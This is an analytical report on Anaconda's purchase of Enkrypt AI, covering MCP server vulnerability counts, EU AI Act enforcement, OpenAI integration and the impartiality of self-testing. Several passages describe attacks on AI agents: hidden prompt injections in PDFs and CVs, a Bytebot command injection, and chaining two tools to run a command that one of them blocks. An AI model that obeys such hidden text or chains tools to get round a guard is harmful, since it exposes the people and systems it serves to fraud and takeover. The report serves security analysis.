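In October, Enkrypt AI also reported missing or faulty authorisation on 41% of servers, possible prompt injection on 35% and command injection on 28%. So at least 41% had some fault, and the total could have been much higher if different servers had different faults. A figure of 73% would not have been surprising even in October.

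The third set is harder to explain. It comes from Anaconda's product page for Enkrypt AI, which is undated but must be from after the purchase because it describes Enkrypt AI as already part of Anaconda. The page was online by late November. If its 64,000 servers include the 25,000 from August, the number of findings should have risen or stayed the same, but it is 40,000 lower.

If the two groups of servers don't overlap, Enkrypt AI has scanned 89,000 servers and found faults on about 55% of them. It would be odd, though, for Anaconda to leave most of Enkrypt AI's findings out of an advertisement.

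More likely, Enkrypt AI changed how it counts findings. It may have merged duplicates, removed false positives or stopped counting minor issues, and then applied the new rules to the old results. The Kubernetes server's drop from 26 findings to five fits this explanation. If that is what happened, 48% is the company's current figure and 73% is out of date. Anaconda hasn't explained the difference, and one of the numbers could also be a mistake.

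### From 17,558 findings to 93

Researchers at the security company Trend Micro have shown how much a vulnerability count can shrink when people check it. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser describe using an AI agent, built on Google's Gemini, to read the code of about 19,000 public repositories for MCP servers. The agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. When the researchers checked a few of these, they found that the agent was flagging every potential issue, although they had told it not to.

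The researchers rewrote the instructions and had the same model remove hallucinations and unproven cases, which left just over 15,000 findings. They gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to a second agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. People reviewed those 438 and confirmed 93 as exploitable, or 21% of what the second agent had kept and 4.1% of the sample.

More than half of the 438 were wrong because the agent ignored the context. For example, it reported that an attacker could use a fault to change a database that the server already let every user change. Another 5% were real faults that nobody was likely to exploit.

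Most of the rest seem to have been cases of missing authentication. Oliveira and Fiser had decided not to count these, because most MCP servers are known to have no authentication. They had told the agent to ignore them, but it failed to do so in 17% of cases. They did count a server as vulnerable if it had authentication that didn't work, and this made up 7.5% of the confirmed faults.

The most common confirmed fault, at 26%, was SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts a database command into text that the server uses in a query. Faults that let an attacker run code on the machine came next, at 22.5%, followed by path traversal at 19%.

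From these results, Oliveira and Fiser estimate that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories (3.1% to 8.6%) contain exploitable vulnerabilities. They started with 4.1% of 19,000, or about 770, and widened that into a range to allow for chance and reviewers' mistakes. The biggest adjustment was for real faults that the second agent may have rejected. Nobody checked the 1,849 findings it rejected, so they assumed it had kept 60% to 100% of the real faults.

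The calculation wrongly multiplies the 4.1%, which is a share of findings, by a number of repositories. Applying it to the 15,000 findings gives about 610 real ones, some of which will be in the same repository. The 93 confirmed faults seem to have come from 68 repositories. Scaling up from 68 gives at most about 450 repositories, or 2.3% of the total, before allowing for chance. The true number is probably lower, because a larger sample would turn up more faults in the same repositories. If the second agent missed 40% of the real faults, the limit rises to about 4%.

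The mistake matters less than it could have because the number of findings happened to be close to the number of repositories. Neither calculation includes faults that the first agent missed.

### How many of the 143,000 findings are real?

If only 4.1% of Enkrypt AI's 143,000 findings were real, about 5,900 would remain. Even if each were on a different server, they would affect less than a quarter of the 25,000 servers.

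But the 4.1% figure is for Trend Micro's agents, and Enkrypt AI's scanner may be much better or worse. The two companies also count different things. Missing authorisation was the most common fault in Enkrypt AI's October scan, and Trend Micro's reviewers would have rejected many such findings.

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much scanners differ. The researchers ran five scanners on the same 100 servers, then tried to reproduce each reported attack on an isolated machine. The last column below multiplies Enkrypt AI's total by each scanner's confirmation rate.

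| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Rate | Out of 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% | 27,000 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 37% | 52,000 |
| A language model by itself | 126 | 64 | 51% | 73,000 |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% | 118,000 |

The number of real faults could be almost anything. Cisco's 0% comes from only two reports, in a mode that checks whether a tool does what its description claims. SCAN-MCP is the researchers' own scanner, and they also judged the results, so an outside test might give it a lower rate. But they counted a report as unconfirmed when they lacked something needed to test it, such as a login, so some of the 26 failures may be real faults.

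The number of reports also depends heavily on a scanner's settings. When Zha and colleagues turned off SCAN-MCP's filters, its reports on the same 100 servers rose from 150 to 519, and confirmed faults rose from 124 to 168. The filters had therefore removed 325 reports that nobody could confirm, along with 44 real faults. A company might leave the filters off to get an impressive total or to avoid missing anything.

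How often a scanner is judged to be right also depends on the standard of proof. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, also used Semgrep, a code scanner that works from fixed rules. They checked 41 of the servers it had flagged and found that it was right about 37 (90%), compared with 19% in the table. Their rate was higher partly because they had kept only faults linked to a tool, and partly because they confirmed faults by reading the code. They counted a fault as real if text from a tool's input reached a dangerous command without any check, whereas Zha and colleagues had to make the attack work.

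Enkrypt AI claimed "0 false positives in critical findings" in October 2025. It didn't say how many findings it had checked, or whether anyone had tried the attacks. The claim could be close to true if a finding only has to be confirmed by reading the code, but it would be much harder to believe if every critical finding had to lead to a working attack.

### What have other researchers found?

Several other counts are close to 73% or higher. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) examined 222 popular MCP servers written in Python and found at least one weakness in 191 of them, or 86%. (This Kumar is at New Mexico State University, not Enkrypt AI.) The team's software reported 15,962 weaknesses, an average of 84 per affected server. Missing authorisation made up 30% of them and missing authentication 15%.

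A weakness here means a mistake that could make software vulnerable under the right conditions, whether or not anyone has a working attack. The study's search rules may also have raised the count. A language model drafted 54 of the rules, and the researchers refined these until they ran without errors and behaved consistently. This shows that the rules work as code, but not that the mistakes they flag are real weaknesses.

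Two security companies have published similar figures. Securin reported vulnerabilities in 70% of 2,518 repositories and put 617 of them, nearly a quarter, at critical risk, both close to Enkrypt AI's numbers. PointGuard AI's *We Tested 36,500 Public MCP Servers. Two-Thirds Aren’t Safe for Enterprise Use* reports that 67% of servers earned a D or an F, which the company describes as carrying "serious security flaws". However, security makes up only half of the grade. The other half covers factors such as how quickly the developer addresses reported issues and how many people have downloaded the server, so a safe but obscure server could get a bad grade.

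Studies with narrower definitions give much lower figures. Hasan and colleagues examined 1,899 open-source servers in 2025 and reported general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and poisoned tool descriptions in 5.5%, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes the study's method as static analysis. The 7.2% is therefore the share of servers that software flagged, and it is about a tenth of Anaconda's figure.

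Li and Gao found 833 vulnerable servers across four catalogues, with rates between 1.2% and 4.4%. They calculated these rates by dividing the number of vulnerable servers by what they call the number of extracted tools. That number probably counts servers, in which case the rates are right, but if it does count tools, the share of vulnerable servers must be higher.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the strictest test. Its software searched 39,884 repositories for places where outside text could reach a dangerous command. It then wrote ordinary-looking requests to an agent and kept rewriting them until the agent called the faulty tool and triggered the fault, or until it ran out of attempts. It found 106 new vulnerabilities, each with a working attack. Even if each was in a different repository, that is under 0.3% of the repositories searched.

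One of them was a command injection in Bytebot, a popular agent that operates a computer. A request to save a file could carry a hidden command, which would run with full control of Bytebot's isolated environment. A user could not have learned of this from the tool's description.

Sun and colleagues' total is low partly because they looked for only three types of fault and left out any that were already public. They also excluded tools designed to run whatever command they receive. Their software also missed some faults. In a test on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities, it missed ten, or 7.7%. But it had discovered 67 of those 130 vulnerabilities itself, so it could have missed as many as ten of the 63 that other people found, or 16%. Even that miss rate is too low to explain why the total is so far below 73%.

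Public records of known faults also give a very low count. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reviewed 119 entries from the public vulnerability catalogue and could validate only 24 as MCP vulnerabilities by February 2026. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), which also searched developers' security notices, found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. These numbers mostly show how few faults anyone had looked for and reported. Sun and colleagues alone have since added 67 entries to the catalogue.

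### Servers that are actually running

All these studies looked mainly at public code, much of which may be unused. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) instead tested servers running on the internet in July 2026. Padilla found 640, ran a full set of tests on 414, and confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand. If each was on a different server, 16% of the tested servers had a confirmed vulnerability, but some may have had several.

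Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, the login system that MCP's optional authorisation rules rely on. Not all of these servers were open to anyone, because some had other protection, such as a fixed password or key. In the only round of measurements that recorded whether servers required credentials, 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, offered tools without requiring any.

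Padilla's choice of servers also raises the 91.8% figure. The tests covered only servers that let an outsider in, which largely excluded those with a proper login. One person ran the tests and judged the results, so someone else needs to repeat them. That may be impossible on the same servers, because 42% of those online on 21 July were gone three days later.

The study did not cover servers that run on a user's own machine, which Padilla thinks may be the majority. Missing authentication usually matters less on those servers.

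### What range does the evidence support?

A reasonable estimate is that about 50% to 85% of MCP servers have some weakness. Anaconda's later figure of 48% is near the bottom of that range, and the 86% for popular Python servers is near the top. Much of the spread probably comes from whether a study counts missing authentication and authorisation. Anaconda's 73% is believable as an estimate of the share of servers with some weakness.

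The share of MCP servers that an attacker could exploit is more likely to be between 1% and 10%. Sun and colleagues' figure of 0.3% is too low because of what they left out. The corrected Trend Micro figure of 2% to 4% is probably the best single estimate for public repositories. That figure could also be too low, since it depends on what two AI agents noticed.

The top of this range is less certain than the bottom. Zha and colleagues confirmed attacks that combine several tools on nine of their 100 servers. In one example, a server had a tool that ran commands but refused dangerous ones, such as deleting files, and another tool that wrote files. An attacker could write the forbidden command into a file and then run the file. Each tool looked reasonably safe when examined separately, so a scanner that checks tools one at a time would miss this. (Enkrypt AI's published list of fault types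 doesn't include such combinations.)

Zha and colleagues confirmed another 105 faults in single tools without saying how many servers had them, so the share of exploitable servers in their sample could be well above 9%. But they also counted tools that run any command a user sends, which Sun and colleagues regard as working as intended. Whether such a tool is a vulnerability depends on who can send it commands. A programmer may want one on their own laptop, but if the invoice agent can call it, an attacker might be able to take over the machine with a line of white text in a PDF.

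In the announcement, DeSanto said that businesses are running AI applications that "already contain exploitable vulnerabilities". Some surely do, but the 73% figure doesn't show how many.

The lower figures aren't especially reassuring either. If 5% of servers are exploitable and a company connects its agents to 20 chosen at random, there is a 64% chance that at least one is exploitable. Scanning servers before connecting to them is sensible even if most of what the scanner reports is harmless, as long as someone has time to review the reports.

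Anaconda could settle much of this cheaply by picking 200 of the 143,000 findings at random, paying outside researchers to try the attacks, and publishing how many worked. A sample of that size would give the share of real faults to within about seven percentage points.

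## How far can software enforce AI laws and standards?

Software can enforce a rule if it can check that rule against a text, an action or a record. Some duties in the EU AI Act can be checked this way, but many depend on what a company uses its AI for and who supervises it. Anaconda wrote in its press release that Enkrypt AI turns the Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework into controls that are "enforced automatically", which gives customers "verifiable compliance". That claim is fair for some duties but overstated for the Act as a whole.

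### A law and a voluntary framework

The EU AI Act is binding, and its requirements depend on a company's role and how risky the use is. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses one in its work. The Act bans a few uses, imposes heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk, and requires companies to disclose chatbots and AI-generated content. Most other uses carry few duties.

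The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list. Hiring is on the list, so if the same company built a second agent to sort job applications, even with the same model and many of the same tools, the company would be both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system.

A company can also become a provider without building anything. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. A personnel department that starts using an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants may have done this. A guardrail that checks one message at a time could easily miss the change, because the classification depends on how the company uses the answers.

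The NIST framework is voluntary and carries no fines. It divides the work into four functions: govern (who is responsible, and under what rules), map (what a system is for and whom it could harm), measure (testing) and manage (what to do about the risks). Red teaming fits "measure" well, and guardrails are one way to manage a risk. Governing and mapping are mostly decisions made by people who know the business. Holistic AI, another compliance vendor, also advertises that it maps all four functions to a customer's AI systems.

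NIST doesn't certify companies against the framework, so "compliance" usually means that a company has met its own interpretation of it, unless a customer contract sets a stricter one.

### What was in force on 2 August 2026?

In the joint blog post about the deal, Anaconda wrote that "critical parts" of the EU AI Act were active as of 2 August. This is true, but they weren't the parts that Enkrypt AI's products fit best. Eight days before the announcement, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI had entered into force and postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which include logging and human oversight. The new dates are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

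| Date | What starts to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans; AI literacy for staff | unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules that already apply | unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on sexual deepfakes without consent and on AI-generated child abuse material | new |
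| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

By early December 2026, everything down to the marking rule applied. The high-risk duties were still a year or more away.

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that the transparency rules apply regardless of a system's risk class. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* explains that companies may have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated content. For example, an email from the invoice agent querying a supplier's bill may need a notice. Software can add a notice to every message, and a guardrail could block messages without one. The machine-readable marks on generated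 content are harder for an outside vendor to supply, because the duty falls on the provider of the system that generates the content.

The AI literacy duty has become weaker. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which is mostly a matter of training, but under the Digital Omnibus they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

The December ban is the part of the new law that most clearly supports guardrails. It covers systems designed to produce the forbidden material, as well as systems that can foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards. Under the Digital Omnibus, possible safeguards include "runtime prompt guardrails" and content filters, which should "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever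 is higher. But the ban took effect four months after Anaconda's statement, and it matters mainly to companies whose systems generate images, video or sound.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the time of the update, they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Until the others are published, Enkrypt AI and its competitors have to judge for themselves what counts as adequate logging or oversight.

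Some systems may be exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. A private company that puts its hiring agent into service in November 2027 doesn't have to meet them until it significantly changes the agent's design. Replacing the model might count as one of these changes, and companies replace models often, so the exemption may not last long for most agents.

### From a PDF to a rule

Enkrypt AI's *Turn AI governance and regulation into enforceable controls* describes the company's policy engine. The customer uploads a policy or regulation as a PDF, and the software proposes controls and links each one to the clause it came from. Someone reviews and approves the controls, then publishes them to a test or live system. The guardrails and the gateway enforce the published controls automatically, but a person has to decide whether the controls match the law.

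The sample policy has three rules. The assistant must not give medical advice, must not promote violence or hate speech, and must protect users' privacy "at all times". A model can check a response against the first two. The privacy rule is much harder to check, because a company can break it by keeping data too long, which doesn't show up in any single response.

In 2025 Enkrypt AI advertised that it could detect violations "across AI-generated content based on any regulation policy". But most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems concern how a company designs, documents and supervises them, so checking a system's output reveals little about whether the company has met those duties.

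The product page doesn't explain well how the policy engine maps to the guardrails. Its FAQ includes that question, but the answer is copied from an earlier one about whether the engine is explainable. In an older blog post (2024), Enkrypt AI promised up to 90% less manual compliance work and 20% lower fines from a single PDF upload. The 20% figure can't be based on fines under the EU AI Act, which entered into force three months after the post.

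Enkrypt AI organises controls in a table that links each clause to a control, the place where the software enforces it, and the evidence that it ran. For the hiring agent, two entries might look like this:

| | Record-keeping | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | Keep logs for at least six months | Assign competent people with authority |
| Control | Store every tool call | Hold each rejection until a recruiter approves it |
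| Enforcement point | MCP gateway | MCP gateway |
| Evidence | Dated log entries | Recruiter's name and time of approval |
| Still unknown | Whether any calls bypassed the gateway | Whether the recruiter read the application |

### Record-keeping

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it runs. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

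Software is good at keeping logs. A hiring agent that handles 300 applications a day and logs ten events for each produces about 550,000 entries in six months. At two kilobytes per entry, they take up about one gigabyte, which costs almost nothing to store. A program can also check every night for gaps in the logs and send an alert if it finds any.

People still have to decide what to log. The appliedAI Institute, which has published guidance for engineers, notes that the Act doesn't specify exactly which data to record. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For this, Article 12 requires logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For hiring, a sensible log would probably include the model's version, the tools it called, the score it gave and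 the reviewer's name. Someone also has to check how long data protection law allows the company to keep rejected applications.

Enkrypt AI collects such records in what it calls an Evidence Pack. According to Enkrypt AI's *Prove your AI controls are working*, the pack lists each control, its owner and approver, any accepted risks, and every decision to allow, block, change or escalate a request. Each decision has a reason code and a tracing number. The pack could save an auditor days of searching.

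A record of a decision proves only that the control ran, although the company describes the pack as "proof that controls work". If an applicant hides an instruction to the model in white text on a CV and the guardrail misses it, the pack will contain a correctly numbered entry showing that the guardrail allowed the CV. The red-teaming results in the pack are better evidence that the guardrail works, though any test with a few hundred prompts is limited.

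### Human oversight

The Act gives both providers and deployers oversight duties. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. Providers must also help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

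Enkrypt AI's gateway can help with part of this by holding rejection letters for approval, and software can also provide a stop button. But recruiters also need to know when the agent tends to be wrong, and no gateway setting can give them that knowledge, or give a junior recruiter the authority to overrule the agent when a manager wants vacancies filled quickly.

Reviewers also need enough time. One recruiter who reviews 300 applications in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the company needs more than six recruiters. The gateway's records would look much the same whether the reviews were rushed or proper, with a name and a time next to every decision. A company could learn more by planting a few applications that the agent has wrongly rejected and counting how many of those rejections the recruiters reverse.

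The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends naming a reviewer and documenting what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where a problem goes next, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Once the company has decided these things, software can store them and route cases accordingly.

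For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Software can require two logins, but it can't easily detect whether the second person looked at the photograph or just agreed with the first.

Checking individual decisions can also miss discrimination. Each rejection letter from the hiring agent may give a plausible reason, even if the agent rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as others. Software can find this by comparing rejection rates across hundreds of applications, but it needs data on the applicants' ethnicity. The Digital Omnibus allows companies to use such data to detect bias only in exceptional cases, and only if no other parties can access it. On a strict reading, a company couldn't send the data to Enkrypt AI's cloud service and would have to run the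 test on its own machines. Somebody would then have to decide whether the difference in rates is justified.

A deployer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. If it finds a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. Software can send these notices, but a person usually has to judge whether an incident is serious.

### Who is liable when a control fails?

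The company that provides or deploys the high-risk system remains responsible for its own duties under the Act, even if it bought the control from someone else. If the gateway stops logging for three months and nobody notices, the regulator will ask the company running the hiring agent for the missing records. That company can try to recover its losses from Anaconda under their contract, but software contracts often limit such claims to roughly what the customer has paid.

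Vendors will have some duties too. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that Article 25 covers anyone who supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system. The supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. A guardrail inside the hiring agent would presumably fall under this rule, which starts to apply to hiring systems in December 2027.

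The rule exempts tools, other than general-purpose models, that anyone can get under a free and open-source licence. Enkrypt AI's free gateway probably qualifies. A company that builds the gateway into a high-risk system without a paid contract may therefore have no right to the vendor's help when a regulator asks how the gateway works.

The Digital Omnibus also made breaches of this rule punishable by fines. But the new wording refers to "providers and operators", and a company that supplies only a guardrail may be neither under the Act's definitions, so it is unclear whether a regulator could fine that company or only its customer.

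The EU AI Act has little to do with the fraudulent €4,800 invoice. If a guardrail misses the attack, the company bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the fraudster, a bank, an insurer or the vendor. The company's contract with Anaconda matters more than any mapping to the Act.

### What does the OpenAI partnership involve?

Enkrypt AI's integration with ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations, can't block a dangerous message, although Anaconda's promise of access to Enkrypt AI's "guardrail controls" suggests that it can. The integration reads records of conversations that have already taken place, so Enkrypt AI's manual describes it as "retrospective, not preventive".

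The records come from OpenAI's Compliance API, which lets outside software download data from a customer's workspace. When OpenAI launched the API in 2024, it said the data included conversations, uploaded files and the list of users. Enkrypt AI's manual also lists the activity of custom agents, queries to connected apps, and prompts and tool calls in Codex. Enkrypt AI's software extracts the text and checks it for prompt injection, personal data, toxic or sexual content, and breaches of the customer's own rules.

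Suppose an employee pastes 500 customers' bank details into ChatGPT at nine in the morning. A scan that night may find them, and the dashboard will show who sent them and which rule the employee broke. By then the details have been on OpenAI's servers all day. Enkrypt AI has read-only access, so an administrator has to deal with the problem. The scan would have skipped a screenshot, because the software doesn't scan images without extractable text.

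A company can place some guardrails between its employees and ChatGPT, despite the manual's claim that it can't. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes security tools that can block sensitive data on an employee's computer or on the company network. A customer that wants to stop the bank details from leaving would also need such a tool. Enkrypt AI's ordinary guardrails can block messages in real time in applications that a company builds itself on OpenAI's models, but the ChatGPT integration doesn't cover those applications.

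The dashboard also links its findings to articles of the EU AI Act and to the NIST framework. This may help an auditor find the relevant rule, but a link to an article doesn't mean the company has broken it. Most office use of ChatGPT isn't high-risk under the Act, and the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

OpenAI keeps the compliance logs for only 30 days. If a company used ChatGPT Enterprise to rank job applicants after December 2027, it would probably need to download the logs regularly to keep six months of records. Enkrypt AI recommends scanning the logs well before the 30 days are up, but a customer would need to check whether Enkrypt AI stores the full logs or only the messages it flags.

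Enkrypt AI calls itself an "official OpenAI compliance partner", but OpenAI's documentation page didn't name it in late November 2026. The page listed setup guides for 14 companies, including Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. It named only one partner, Relativity, as supporting the updated logs of conversation messages, although Enkrypt AI says in its manual that it covers conversations too.

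The list may be incomplete, since three of the eight partners VentureBeat named at the API's launch (Forcepoint, Global Relay and Smarsh) were also missing from it in November. The customer creates the access key and chooses its permissions, so the integration could probably work even if Enkrypt AI had no formal status with OpenAI.

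## Can a platform owner test its own platform impartially?

A platform owner can test its own platform impartially when it is looking for faults to fix, but outsiders have less reason to trust the scores it publishes for its own products. Anaconda supplies Python packages, models, the coding agent Kilo and software for running AI jobs, and it now owns Enkrypt AI, which tests such products for safety. If Enkrypt AI finds a serious fault in Kilo, Anaconda could lose customers by publishing it.

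Ownership can affect a score without anyone lying. Testers decide which attacks to use, how strict the automatic judge should be and when to stop looking. They may also repeat a test and publish the result they like best. Suppose an agent fails 10% of attacks, and a tester runs five tests of 100 random attacks each. The lowest of the five failure rates will be between 6% and 7% on average. Publishing only that result would usually understate the failure rate, even though the test was genuine.

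Anaconda has a stronger conflict of interest over Kilo, its coding agent, than over the models it offers. It didn't make the Meta, Google and Mistral models in AI Catalyst, so it would lose little by dropping one that does badly. It also adds no markup to the tokens that Kilo's users buy, so it has little reason to steer them towards a particular model. But Kilo competes with Claude Code and Codex, and Anaconda can't easily replace it. If Enkrypt AI ranked coding agents, readers would have more reason to distrust that ranking than its ranking of models.

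Enkrypt AI had a stake in its test results before the sale too. It sold protection against the risks its tests found, so it had a reason to find many. In the joint post, Anaconda wrote that Enkrypt AI had tested models from Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and found "exploitable attack categories in every one". This is probably true, but it also helps sell Enkrypt AI's products. The purchase adds a reason to find few faults in Anaconda's products. The two incentives don't cancel out, because a company with both might exaggerate the faults in other companies' software and play down those in its own.

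### The case for built-in testing

An independent test helps only the companies that pay for one. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent with ten serious faults. A strict outside tester finds nine of the ten, but only 50 companies hire one, so together they learn of 450 faults. A less strict test that comes with the platform finds six of the ten, and 800 companies run it, so together they learn of 4,800. These numbers are invented, but far more people use a feature when it is already there. The built-in test would have to be extremely lenient to do less good overall.

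A platform owner can also fix what it finds. If Enkrypt AI's staff discover that Kilo obeys instructions hidden in a file, they can take the attack to Kilo's engineers and run it again on the next version before anyone installs it. An outsider could only report the problem and wait. Agarwal said in the press release that trust "can't be added after an agent ships". His company sells guardrails for agents already in use, so the claim is odd, but he is right that early fixes are usually cheaper.

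Anaconda has selfish reasons to want honest results, too. Large companies pay it because they trust its judgement about software, and that trust would suffer if an agent it had cleared committed fraud. This incentive is strongest when customers can trace a failure back to the test. They could trace a €4,800 payment through the gateway's logs, but they might never notice a slow leak of personal data.

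Anaconda also calls Enkrypt AI's product "vendor-neutral and cloud-agnostic". That seems fair as a description of its compatibility, since it can test many companies' models, but its owner could still have a stake in the results.

### Who relies on the result?

When Anaconda tests Kilo for faults before a release, it is doing quality control, which is standard at software companies and isn't expected to be independent. A bank that uses Enkrypt AI to test its own invoice agent is mostly doing the same thing. The bank wants a strict test, and Anaconda usually gains nothing by overrating the agent.

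Independence matters more when people have to rely on a test they didn't run. A bank might use published safety scores to choose between Kilo and Claude Code, or an auditor might read a summary of test results. Neither can see the choices that shaped the results, or the tests that the company ran but left out.

Some tests serve both purposes. Suppose the bank built its invoice agent with Kilo, using packages from Anaconda's collection. The bank ordered the test, but the fault may be in something Anaconda supplied. The report could correctly state that the agent paid a fraudulent invoice but recommend another guardrail when replacing the package would be better. The bank can partly protect itself by having its own engineers read the individual failures as well as the recommendations.

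### Who else has bought AI security companies?

SecurityWeek, a trade publication, had counted more than 240 cybersecurity deals in 2026 by late August, according to Kovacs's *Fortinet Acquires AI Security Company Virtue AI*. The table covers some of the closest comparisons from 2025 and 2026, including two in which the buyer hired people without buying the whole company.

| Buyer mainly sells | Deal | Date | Price | What became of the product |
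|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic and Humanloop's team | August 2025 | not given | closed |
| Models | OpenAI and Promptfoo | March 2026 | not given | still open source; also going into OpenAI's agent platform |
| Models | Anthropic and Opaque | October 2026 | not given | company closing; open-source work continues |
| Models | Cohere and AISLE | October 2026 | not given | planned for Cohere's platform |
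| Social media and models | Meta and part of Virtue AI's team | June 2026 | not given | stayed with Virtue AI |
| Software platform | Anaconda and Enkrypt AI | August 2026 | not given | still on sale |
| Security | SailPoint and Entro | June 2026 | about $200 million | not clear yet |
| Security | Fortinet and Virtue AI | August 2026 | not given | planned for Fortinet's AI security range |
| Security | CrowdStrike and Fiddler AI | November 2026 | about $400 million | not clear yet |
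| Security | CrowdStrike and Dreadnode | November 2026 | about $100 million | planned for CrowdStrike's agent security product |

Model developers have the most obvious conflict of interest, because a bad score for a model hurts their main product. The clearest example is OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, which makes a program for testing models and agents. OpenAI (2026) plans to make Promptfoo's security tests a "native part" of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and running agents. OpenAI therefore owns the model, the platform and the test, while Anaconda owns only the last two.

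Anthropic's deal with Opaque is less of a problem. Opaque's technology uses hardware to protect sensitive data while an AI system works on it (Coker, 2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*), so Anthropic wasn't buying a company that evaluates its models. Cohere's choice, AISLE, finds and repairs unknown faults in important software, which isn't mainly a way of evaluating models either.

Security companies usually have less to lose from a bad score for a model or a coding agent, but they do sell remedies. CrowdStrike plans to use Dreadnode's findings to generate recommendations inside its security product, and the recommended fix could be another CrowdStrike product. SailPoint, which makes access-control software, could face a similar temptation with Entro.

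Virtue AI sold red teaming, guardrails and governance tools, much like Enkrypt AI. In June, three of Virtue AI's founders and other staff went to Meta's AI laboratory, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Fortinet bought the company two months later. Cooley (2026), the law firm that advised Virtue AI, confirms both deals. Customers still have a product whose owner doesn't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, but some of the people who knew it best have left.

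### What does the missing price hide?

The closest comparison with an available price is Dreadnode, which attacks agents with more than 100 tactics and also looks for faults in MCP servers. CrowdStrike is paying a reported $495 million for Dreadnode and Fiddler AI together, with about four-fifths of it for Fiddler (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). That leaves about $99 million for Dreadnode. SailPoint's $200 million price for Entro is also a reported figure (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*).

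A different comparison gives a much lower number. Futurum Group's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* puts investors' valuation of Promptfoo at $86 million in July 2025, a little under four times the roughly $23 million it had raised. At the same ratio, Enkrypt AI, which raised $2.35 million, would be worth about $9 million. That is less than a tenth of Dreadnode's price, and there's no good reason to prefer either estimate. Investors' valuations aren't sale prices, and a company that needed little outside money may be worth more than the ratio suggests.

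Without the price, we can't tell whether Anaconda paid for a leading product or mainly for a small team of specialists, or how much it has to earn from Enkrypt AI to justify the purchase. A high price could put more pressure on the testers to help with sales, but it would be weak evidence about whether their results are fair.

The undisclosed price reveals little, because other buyers of AI security companies have also kept prices private. OpenAI didn't disclose what it paid for Promptfoo, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Fortinet said only that the amount it paid for Virtue AI, which had raised $30 million in 2025, was immaterial to its business.

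### What happened to the tools afterwards?

Promptfoo, an open-source AI red-teaming tool, offers the best evidence so far. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep the program open source and to continue supporting a range of companies' models. More than 350,000 developers had used it by then. Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

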